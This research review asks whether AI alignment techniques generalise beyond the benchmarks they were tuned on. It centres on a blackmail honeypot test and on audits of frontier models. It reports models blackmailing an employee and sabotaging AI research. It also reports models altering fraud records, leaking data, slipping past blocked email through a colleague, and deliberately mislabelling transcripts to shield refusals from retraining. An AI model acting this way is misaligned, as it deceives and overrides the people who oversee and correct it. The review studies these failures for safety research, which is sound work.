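They also tried the approach on one much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to improve it. The best data set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that the approach can work at that scale. However, the Petri score was also used for tuning, so this result is not an independent test, unlike the audits of the small models.

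The checks on general ability were also fairly loose. Anthropic says that the methods improved the safety scores without degrading capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The test used only 200 prompts, so each drop was within the margin of error, and the check would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell, even though some of the methods started from the same model.

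Nobody has tested whether these gains survive later training. Developers often continue to train a model on coding or other tasks, and *DataShield* (2026), a paper on risky training data, notes that this can weaken the model's refusals. Chen and colleagues did not run extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks after applying their methods, so a fix that passed every test might still stop working before the model reached users.

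## Training against a blackmail test: a near-zero score and what it did not show

The most direct way to raise a model's score on a safety test is to train it on imitations of the test. Anthropic tried this with a test that tempts AI agents to blackmail people, and the rate of misbehaviour fell to about 1%. But the training did not improve the model's results in a broader audit. Training on a much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which the model only gave advice, lowered the rate just as far and led to better audit results.

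### The agentic misalignment test

Agentic misalignment means that an AI agent takes harmful actions nobody asked for, usually to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic published a test for it in 2025. The model handles email for a fictional company, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gives it a goal, such as serving American interests. From the emails it learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can let the wipe go ahead or blackmail Kyle by threatening to reveal the affair. In other versions it can leak company secrets or put an employee in danger.

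Scenarios like this are called honeypots, because they give the model something to gain by misbehaving. Models from many developers resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The models often acknowledged that blackmail was wrong, then reasoned that their goal justified it. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime.

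Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that mostly talked to users, but not for agents that could act. They suspect that in situations the training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

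Two results fit this explanation. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public summary of the work, reports that when the team ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. More training of the same kind would probably not have fixed the problem.

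### Training on imitations of the test

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. They collected the model's responses and used another model to remove those that showed misbehaviour. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Training Sonnet 4 on them lowered its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15% across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

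That is a small gain, given that every transcript showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test. The problem seems to have been the reasoning given in the responses. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system and refuses, but most of the published excerpt is about boat safety and the rival's record, with little about why sabotage would be wrong.

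In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information in the agentic misalignment test from 4.6% to about 24%. Filtering harmful actions out of the transcripts made no meaningful difference. As in the earlier experiment, choosing transcripts by the action alone had less effect than one would expect.

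Kutasov and colleagues then improved the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt when generating them, for example to work openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the model discussed its values as well as refusing. Training on responses generated with the best set of instructions cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a larger dataset of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

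### Advice to a user instead of a temptation

In the next dataset, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the model has nothing to gain. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can respond, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number, and suggests ways to speed up approvals while keeping people in charge of the riskier decisions.

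| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Imitations of the test, filtered for good actions | 30M | 15% |
| Imitations, with responses that discuss ethics | About 30M | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85M | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3M | About 1% |

Training on the advice set matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced better results than training on either the smaller or the larger set of imitations on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misbehaviour.

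Training on advice chats doesn't automatically have this effect. To make the dataset, Claude wrote a scenario based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the user's question, drafted a response, and rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped revising the question, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the response, it was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. A team that had tried the same idea with first drafts might have concluded that chat training doesn't carry over to agents.

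The training involved only talk and the test involved action, so this is a success at one of the harder steps of transfer, a change of task structure. But the advice set was not independent of the test, because the process that generated it began with a description of the behaviour the researchers were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also tried many variants of their datasets, so the 1% may make the training look somewhat better than it is, and the audit is better evidence.

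### How a good score can hide the same behaviour

Suppose an agent would give in to 200 of 1,000 kinds of temptation. A test covers ten of the 1,000, and the agent fails two. If training fixes only those two, the failure rate on the test drops from 20% to 0, but the agent would still give in to the other 198. The test gave a fair estimate of the overall rate before training, but afterwards the failure rate on it would be 0 whether or not training had also fixed the other 198.

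The developer is then worse off in one respect, because a test that used to reveal the problem no longer does. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call such training risky. They still think it makes sense for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one known jailbreak, because the test then covers most of what needs fixing. However, they regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure.

After the advice training, the same low rate of blackmail is stronger evidence that the model learned something more general, because nothing in those chats teaches it what to do with a compromising email.

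### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on imitations of the test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 prompts from the expanded test suite. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations unlike those it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

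This comparison can't isolate the effect of the imitations, because Anthropic also changed other parts of its training between these models. The controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are therefore stronger evidence that training on imitations of the test does little for wider behaviour. In the system card's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier Claude models on every measure of harmful autonomous action. Still, it shows that a released model can score almost perfectly on the test and have plenty of room to improve elsewhere.

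Sonnet 4.5 often said that it was being tested, which was another reason to doubt the score. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly caused the model's low rates of deception. To investigate, Anthropic found directions in the model's activations linked to fiction, fakery or testing, and suppressed them while the model worked through the scenarios.

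| Scenarios | Misbehaviour normally | With test awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots like those in training | 0 of 100 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 0 of 50 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% |
| Original blackmail scenario | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180, or about 7% |

The last row comes from a later study, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports the counts and a fall from 71% to 3% in the share of runs in which the model's output identified the scenario as a test.

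Most of the directions in the first experiment had smaller effects than the maximum in the table. Suppressing ten random directions caused no misbehaviour on the first set of honeypots, so disturbing the model isn't enough to produce the effect. But suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one run it deleted incriminating files without comment, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves on its own. Sonnet 4's normal misbehaviour rates were still higher, at about 11% on the first set and over 40% on research sabotage. Test awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement.

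The public summary says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Yet in a passage of the Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it withheld the full results because the model so often recognised the scenarios. It also said it did not trust the suite to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

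If misbehaviour comes partly from what models learn in pretraining, adding better material at that stage should reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on synthetic documents, then on a small, general set of chats so that it could hold a conversation. Some documents were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, and they described the characters' reasons and feelings.

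Training on a large set of both kinds of story lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The 19% can't be compared with the earlier 1%, because the starting models differed and the 1% is an average over three tests. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

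The gains also survived further training. The researchers gave four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the versions that started better aligned stayed ahead. The researchers don't claim this would hold if the later training rewarded cheating.

Another, much simpler change was to the harmlessness training environments, most of which were chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers kept the user's request the same but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved faster on the honeypot tests. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that this "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but in its results section it calls the improvement "small but significant". Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell from this experiment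 how much the tools contributed.

### Model spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why examples of good behaviour can teach so little. An example shows what to do, but is usually consistent with several reasons for doing it. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a taste for affordable things. They trained another on documents that explained the same preferences as a taste for American things. They then trained both models on identical chats expressing those preferences. The first model came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

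They trained the models on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents are based on a model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on short chats without tools and ran the agentic misalignment test.

| Model | Before | Chats with written reasoning | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
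| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents and the chats each did much worse alone than together. But with much more fine-tuning data, chats with written reasoning did as well as the combination on Qwen3-32B, and both methods scored close to zero. The documents may only reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference between the two methods.

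The choice of spec probably helped as well. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and these are the two mistakes that could lead a model to blackmail someone in this test. The result is therefore good evidence that the training transfers from chat to action, but weaker evidence that it transfers to other kinds of failure.

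In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared a spec containing only rules with longer versions. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values behind the rules cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

### Attempts at other laboratories

The comparison between imitating the test and giving advice comes from Anthropic alone, but two other companies have tried related training. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied a similar method to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on advice chats improved results on all four of its alignment tests, including agentic misalignment, and training on synthetic documents improved results on most of them. The team spent many weeks getting the document training to work at all, and repeatedly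 damaged the model's general abilities while trying.

That team also found that chat training can produce a misleadingly good score. Its chats contained no tool calls, so training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. If the model can't send email, it can't send a blackmail threat, and it may invent an ethical reason for not trying. Mixing in ordinary training data helped. Researchers who train on chats and test on agents need to rule out lost tool skills as the cause of a good score.

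OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional scenarios, another on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The good documents helped on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled them. But on most of the seven chat tests, good and bad documents led to similar results, and the three models had similar average scores across the agentic tests.

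Blackmail was one of the exceptions. In a version of the original scenario, the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents, and substantially better than the one trained on neither. If OpenAI had used only this test, the method would have looked successful.

The negative result is consistent with the Qwen experiments, in which documents also had little effect unless alignment training followed. It is harder to reconcile with the drop from 65% to 19%, which followed only a general set of chats, though some of those concerned harmlessness. OpenAI's documents also described particular choices, while Anthropic's discussed principles at length. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation of why their methods work.

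### What audits still found in summer 2026

By 2026 the published scenarios no longer distinguished between models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models from four companies on two of them, and none of the 48 responses used the harmful tool. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and calls for harder, less public ones. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose pretraining ended before the test came out.

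In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures by inventing scenarios and running them with Petri, the auditing tool Chen and colleagues also used. The table gives the highest rate they found for each of four kinds of behaviour, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8.

| What the model did | Highest rate | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaged AI research it objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
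| Altered company records that could reveal a fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sent confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Mislabelled transcripts to protect behaviour it approved of | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% | 74% |

These rates are not a fair ranking of the models. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version that would make that model fail. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but it may still have suspected a test.

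Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test. In one case, it was working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found signs that the company had overstated a safety result. It raised this internally, and leadership told it to drop the matter. After the company's systems blocked the model's emails to outsiders, it gave the evidence to a nervous junior researcher and drafted a question for her to post where other companies would see it.

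The mislabelling experiment is the most controlled of the four. A model read transcripts in which another AI refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that AI had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this instead, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. With an explicit option to decline, it still gave the wrong label in 17% of cases.

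In these Claude examples the model was defending something it considered right, whereas the blackmail test mostly concerns a model defending itself or its assigned goal. Training a model to reason about ethics might make it less likely to misbehave to protect itself or its goal, but no less likely, or even more likely, to misbehave in defense of something it considers right. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

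Mislabelling also affects the audits. Lynch and colleagues asked the model that runs Petri's conversations to label the behaviour it had just seen, and told it that a "non-compliant" label would lead to the refusal being removed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three models gave a wrong label in 30 runs. An automated audit can reveal behaviour that a narrower test misses, but its verdict may depend on what the auditing model is told about how the verdict will be used.

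## What causes the failures, and how the cases differ

The table compares the seven cases. The last column gives the interpretation that better fits the evidence, though in some cases only slightly.

| Technique | Tuned on | What changed | What happened to the gain | Evidence points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training with the confidence loss | Two-way language questions with balanced labels | Chat preferences, or a supervisor's verdict the student could see | Disappeared on preferences, mostly disappeared with the verdict | Conditional |
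| Methods from the automated search | Chat preferences, with two small models | Mathematics, code, a much larger model | Ranged from almost no loss to actual harm | Conditional, apart from the dataset shortcuts, which were overfitted |
| Debate | Questions about stories the judge couldn't read | Questions with nothing hidden | Became mixed | Conditional |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and similar methods | Balanced questions on which truth stands out | Salient distractions, rare positives, questions with no answer | Shrank or disappeared | Conditional |
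| Lie-detecting probes | One kind of lie | Another reason for lying | Often fell to chance, sometimes below it | Overfitted for many probes, conditional for specialised ones |
| Safety training tuned on one benchmark | One test of jailbreaks or prompt injection | Other tests of the same failure | Mostly disappeared | Overfitted, with one possible exception |
| Training on imitations of the blackmail test | Scenarios like those in the test | A broad audit | Did not appear in the audit | Overfitted |

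A lie-detection probe that spots lies a model was instructed to tell may be useful to someone who only worries about such lies. But the probe is overfitted if its score came from some feature of the instructions unrelated to lying.

### Shortcuts in the data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model could learn into nested groups. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting in the usual sense. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from other sources. An overfitted technique can fail in either of these last two ways.

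"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always show stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but it can only guess once the shapes move. Shape, size and position each separated stars from moons in the training pictures, so nothing in the data could show the network which of them mattered.

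Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system for spotting pneumonia in X-rays that did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. One of the AI agents in the automated search did something similar when it grouped programs by the model that had written them.

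For example, a lie detector could flag any answer that contradicts what the model believes, or it could flag any answer longer than ten words.

| Set | Answer | Words | Belief rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Lie | 18 | Flags | Flags |
| Tuning | Lie | 14 | Flags | Flags |
| Tuning | Honest | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Tuning | Honest | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| New | Lie | 5 | Flags | Passes |
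| New | Lie | 3 | Flags | Passes |
| New | Honest | 21 | Passes | Flags |
| New | Honest | 16 | Passes | Flags |

The belief rule and the length rule are both right on every tuning item. In the new set, the lies are blunt denials and the honest answers come with explanations, so the length rule is always wrong, while the belief rule is still always right.

In most new datasets, the old link between length and lying holds for only some of the answers. The length rule gets exactly those answers right, so its accuracy is 90% if the link holds for 90% of answers, 50% if it holds for half, and zero if it fully reverses. The same shortcut can therefore lower accuracy slightly, to chance, or below chance, so we can't infer much about the cause of a drop from its size.

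If a technique's gain comes from a shortcut, its score should stay high on a new subject where the shortcut feature still predicts the label, fall to chance where the feature has no link to the label, and fall below chance where the link reverses. Several lie-detecting probes behaved this way when researchers separated honesty from obedience.

### Underspecification

A model that has learned a wrong rule, such as a shortcut, can still score well when its training process is underspecified. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training process as underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The score can't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details of training decide which one comes out.

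One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 1.2 and D is 1, so early case counts fit both versions equally well. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first version, compared with only about 1.5% in the second.

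They found the same problem when they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos was of little or no use in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

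Underspecification explains the spread between copies, but not why the average fell by 56 points, since every copy did badly on pixelated photos. A larger classifier with much more pretraining was more accurate on both ordinary and altered photos, but its copies still varied far more on some altered photos than on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the shortcut gives the best score on the tuning data. In one set of skin photos, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, and the marks carried information that the photos alone might not. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse, so training would favour the shortcut whatever the random seed.

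In an experiment closer to alignment, Ying and colleagues took a language model's activations and removed the directions that separate true from false across many kinds of statement. They then trained new probes on one kind of statement at a time. These probes still did well on the kind they were trained on, but their performance fell towards chance on the others. A high score on one kind of statement therefore doesn't show whether a probe has found a general direction or a narrow one.

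If underspecification is the cause, retraining with new seeds should leave the tuning score about the same but change the score on the new task. CCS probes have sometimes split this way, with some following the truth and others following a character's false beliefs. But if every copy fails alike, that doesn't prove the failure is structural, because the way a model learns may lead it to the same wrong rule each time, even when a better rule would score just as well. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position to tell stars from moons, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

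### Conditions that the new task lacks

A technique that works only under certain conditions can fail when they don't hold, even if it has learned nothing false. Debate can give a judge facts from a story the judge hasn't read, but not when the judge has already read everything. One of the automated methods relied on the student's own untrained answers, which were poor on code. The confidence loss set its threshold by assuming that half of the labels were positive.

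Restoring the condition should restore the gain, even if the subject stays the same. For label balance, Canavan and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they varied the balance and kept the data source the same. Their results also showed that the requirement isn't simply balanced labels, since a training set with only wrong solutions did no harm. Nobody has run such a test for the automated method.

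Some conditions are hard to notice. Overlap density, another method from Wen and colleagues, scored 0.75 on chat. It keeps the half of the training data on which the supervisor's labels best match the student's internal representations. For instance, it favours an example if the most similar examples have the same label. This should help when the supervisor's mistakes are scattered. But if the supervisor always prefers the longer reply, similar examples may share the same wrong label, and the method could keep the mistakes and discard correct labels that disagree with them.

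One could also say that a shortcut works under a condition, since the length rule works wherever lies are longer than honest answers. The cases differ in whether we have reason to expect the condition to hold on the real task. People will often have to judge work based on documents they haven't read, but there is no reason to expect an AI's most dangerous lies to be its longest.

### Training that covers only one format

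Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible explanations for Claude 4's blackmail: its safety training rewarded such behaviour by mistake, its training on other skills encouraged it, or its safety training left a gap. They favour the third explanation because nearly all of the safety training was chat.

The researchers' evidence includes a baseline model that became better aligned during further reinforcement learning. This is good reason to doubt that the safety training itself taught blackmail. But that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is much weaker evidence on whether training on other skills contributed.

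The researchers suggest that the preference model, which scores answers during training, was also a poor judge of how to behave in these situations. When they used its scores to choose which imitations of the test to train on, the result was even worse than when another model removed the transcripts that showed misbehaviour. If they are right, more training against the same preference model might not have helped much.

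Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to the training chats helped a little, even though the requests stayed the same. We would expect this if the missing format were a cause. But training on chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas helped far more, and those chats had no tools. Training on conversation can therefore improve how a model acts when it has tools, and the content of the original chats must have been part of the problem.

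Format also affects what a model learns from the same content. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as chats with the same information, then trained separate models on the documents and the chats. The models trained on documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think models have already learned to pick up facts from documents, while a chat might teach the model that the assistant invents things about itself.

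### Selection among many variants

A long search can pick a winner that was merely lucky. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a bound that helps to show how much this matters. If a researcher tries M variants on n test items and treats all the variants alike, then with probability 1 − δ:

true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

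The true error here is the error on new items from the same source. With 2,000 test items and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.7 percentage points for one variant, 4.4 for 100 and 5.5 for 10,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of variants. Goldblum and colleagues likewise found that choosing the best of many models on validation data caused little overfitting.

So selection alone is a weaker explanation than it might seem, at least with a large test set. But the bound assumes that the researcher fixed the variants before seeing any test results. Wen and colleagues' agents kept adjusting their methods to the scores, and sometimes used the scores to recover individual labels. The bound also covers only new items from the same source as the test set. If a variant uses a shortcut, a larger test set will measure the shortcut's success more precisely.

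If the variant that scored best on the benchmark did so by luck, it should do worse on new items from the same source, and the drop should be larger when more variants were tried or the test set was smaller.

Choosing among seeds is a special case because an agent that keeps the seed with the best tuning score may gain nothing on other datasets, even if that seed's advantage on the tuning data is real. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, which compared copies of a model trained with different seeds, a copy's score on ordinary photos had no clear link to its score on most altered ones.

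### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that every problem needs its own method. Goldblum and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with two answers. In the second, every method does badly on some task that another method does perfectly.

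Suppose a method has seen the labels of two items and must predict the label of a third. If every combination of labels is equally likely, the first two labels carry no information about the third. Any prediction is therefore right in half of the combinations, so the expected accuracy is 50%.

No supervision technique can therefore work on every conceivable task. Matching the imaginary reader's private taste for poems that mention the sun is an extreme example of a task where a technique can fail. Any claim that a technique is general depends on an assumption about which tasks people will actually face.

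A technique may still be useful on a wide range of real tasks, because the 50% average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of those are random noise. Goldblum and colleagues measure randomness with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. But for most of the real datasets they tried, the researchers could use trained neural networks to compress the labels to well below the size that random labels would need.

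Real tasks also share some structure. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained networks designed for photos on them. The networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new rows of the same tables. The researchers attribute this to a general bias toward simple patterns, which language models also have, even before any training.

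A preference for simplicity makes broad learning possible, but it doesn't ensure that a model learns the right rule, because shortcuts are often simple too. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn shortcuts because they are easier to learn than the intended rule. "Longer answers are lies" is a much simpler rule than one that depends on what a model believes.

The theorems also don't explain the seven failures. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a task that a method can't learn from a trained model that fails on unfamiliar data. Most of the cases are closer to the second. For example, probes trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets did well on each of them. The task was therefore learnable, and the probes trained on narrower data had learned something else.

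### Gains that vanished, shrank, reversed or survived

When a technique's gain disappears on a new task, as the confidence loss's did on chat preferences, that result alone is consistent with almost any cause. A technique can end up no better than its baseline because the new task lacks a condition it needs, because the shortcut it exploited doesn't help there, or because it won the original benchmark by luck.

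A gain that shrinks on a new task suggests the technique relied on several features of the original task, only some of which the new one shares. The best automated method kept nearly all its gain on mathematics and about half on code. But a single shortcut that is slightly less reliable on the new data would also shrink the gain.

Reversals are more informative, because luck can't easily explain a detector with an AUROC well below 0.5. But with training methods, a reversal can also come from a missing condition, as it probably did when one of the automated methods made results on code worse.

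The clearest successes were the advice chats, some broadly trained lie detectors, and safety training tuned on several benchmarks. None of them underwent every kind of test, and Anthropic notes that even its varied audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

### What went with good transfer

Varied tuning data is the most common feature of these successes. The best comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave the same kind of agent the same model to fix and found that the methods transferred much better when the agents tuned on several benchmarks.

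The evidence from lie detectors is promising but harder to interpret. *Did you lie?* tested three detectors that read activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on instructed lies, where 0.5 is guessing, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models trained to hide something. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes, trained on 28 families of falsehoods, were highly effective in the same setting. But their probes were also more complex, so the variety of training data may not fully explain the better results.

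Their probes, trained largely on chats, also transferred to agents with a secret side task. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, they reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved as the training set grew, but the researchers drew equally from all 28 families at every size, so this shows the value of more data, not of more variety. In another set of scenarios, the researchers had to ask the agent a more specific question because a general one caused false alarms in long runs.

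Adding more varied training datasets doesn't always help. When Canavan and colleagues added more datasets of true and false statements to their easy training data, performance in early tests on mathematics problems with distractions stayed about the same. Similarly, the 22 language datasets in the original weak-to-strong experiments covered many subjects but shared one answer format and one label balance. A new dataset can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, so ten datasets in which lies are always longer than honest answers are no better than one for ruling out the length rule.

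Explaining the reasons for good behaviour was also associated with better transfer in both the advice chats and the documents about a model's values. This fits the underspecification theory, because many motives could lead a model to refuse blackmail, and an explanation rules some of them out.

Using a more capable model sometimes helped too. Training on easy questions worked better for detecting malicious commands when the model was larger, and in *Did you lie?* all the detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. But their performance still dropped on trained-in lies, even with fairly capable models.

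## What evidence separates a general technique from an overfitted one

Varied tuning data was associated with good transfer in these cases, but a developer needs to know whether a new technique's gain will transfer before relying on it. The seven tests in the table can help. They catch different problems, so passing only one is weak evidence that the gain will transfer.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
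|---|---|---|
| Freeze the settings and use a fresh dataset | Luck on the old test items | Shortcuts that both datasets share |
| Leave out whole task families during tuning | Reliance on quirks of the tuned families | Families unlike any in the test |
| Tune the baselines as hard as the technique | A gain that only reflects extra tuning | Whether the gain carries over |
| Remove the structure the technique supposedly exploits, then restore it | A wrong explanation of why it works | Whether the real task has that structure |
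| State in advance where it should fail | An explanation that someone made up afterwards | Failures that nobody thought of |
| Have outsiders test it on hidden data | Tuning to the test, deliberate or not | Whether the hidden data resembles the real task |
| Report every attempt | A lucky winner among hidden failures | Shortcuts and missing conditions |

### The best of many useless variants

Picking the best of many noisy scores can produce a large false gain. In a hypothetical example, a team tests 150 variants of a technique, all with a true gain of zero. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will average about 8 points, or about 2.65 standard deviations above zero.

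Real variants are often tested on the same questions, so they share some of their errors. If shared errors make up half of the variance, the expected best score falls to about 5.6 points. Either way, the team can check the winner with little extra work by running it again on fresh data with the same settings. Its expected gain on the new data is zero, but with this much noise a single retest could still easily show a gain of 2 or 3 points.

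Chen and colleagues say the figure they compare with human researchers' ideas is probably too high, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much public rankings of AI models overstate the top model's score. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranked the models again on each sample. They measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark, then scaled the difference down because the samples were smaller than the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high, with the largest error on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

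On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than that. Two entries shared first place, but the third-place entry ranked first in about 26% of the random samples, almost as often as either leader.

To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and then scored the top-ranked model on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced the gap to 0.73. Keeping the test questions private wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from noise, not from tuning to the questions. A larger test reduces it, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

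### Held-out data that researchers use too often

The team in the invented example could have listed its 150 variants before seeing any scores. Researchers usually look at one result before designing the next variant, which can make a held-out dataset an unreliable test much sooner.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They made 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no rule could be right more than half the time on new data. They used half of the examples for training and half for checking. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half.

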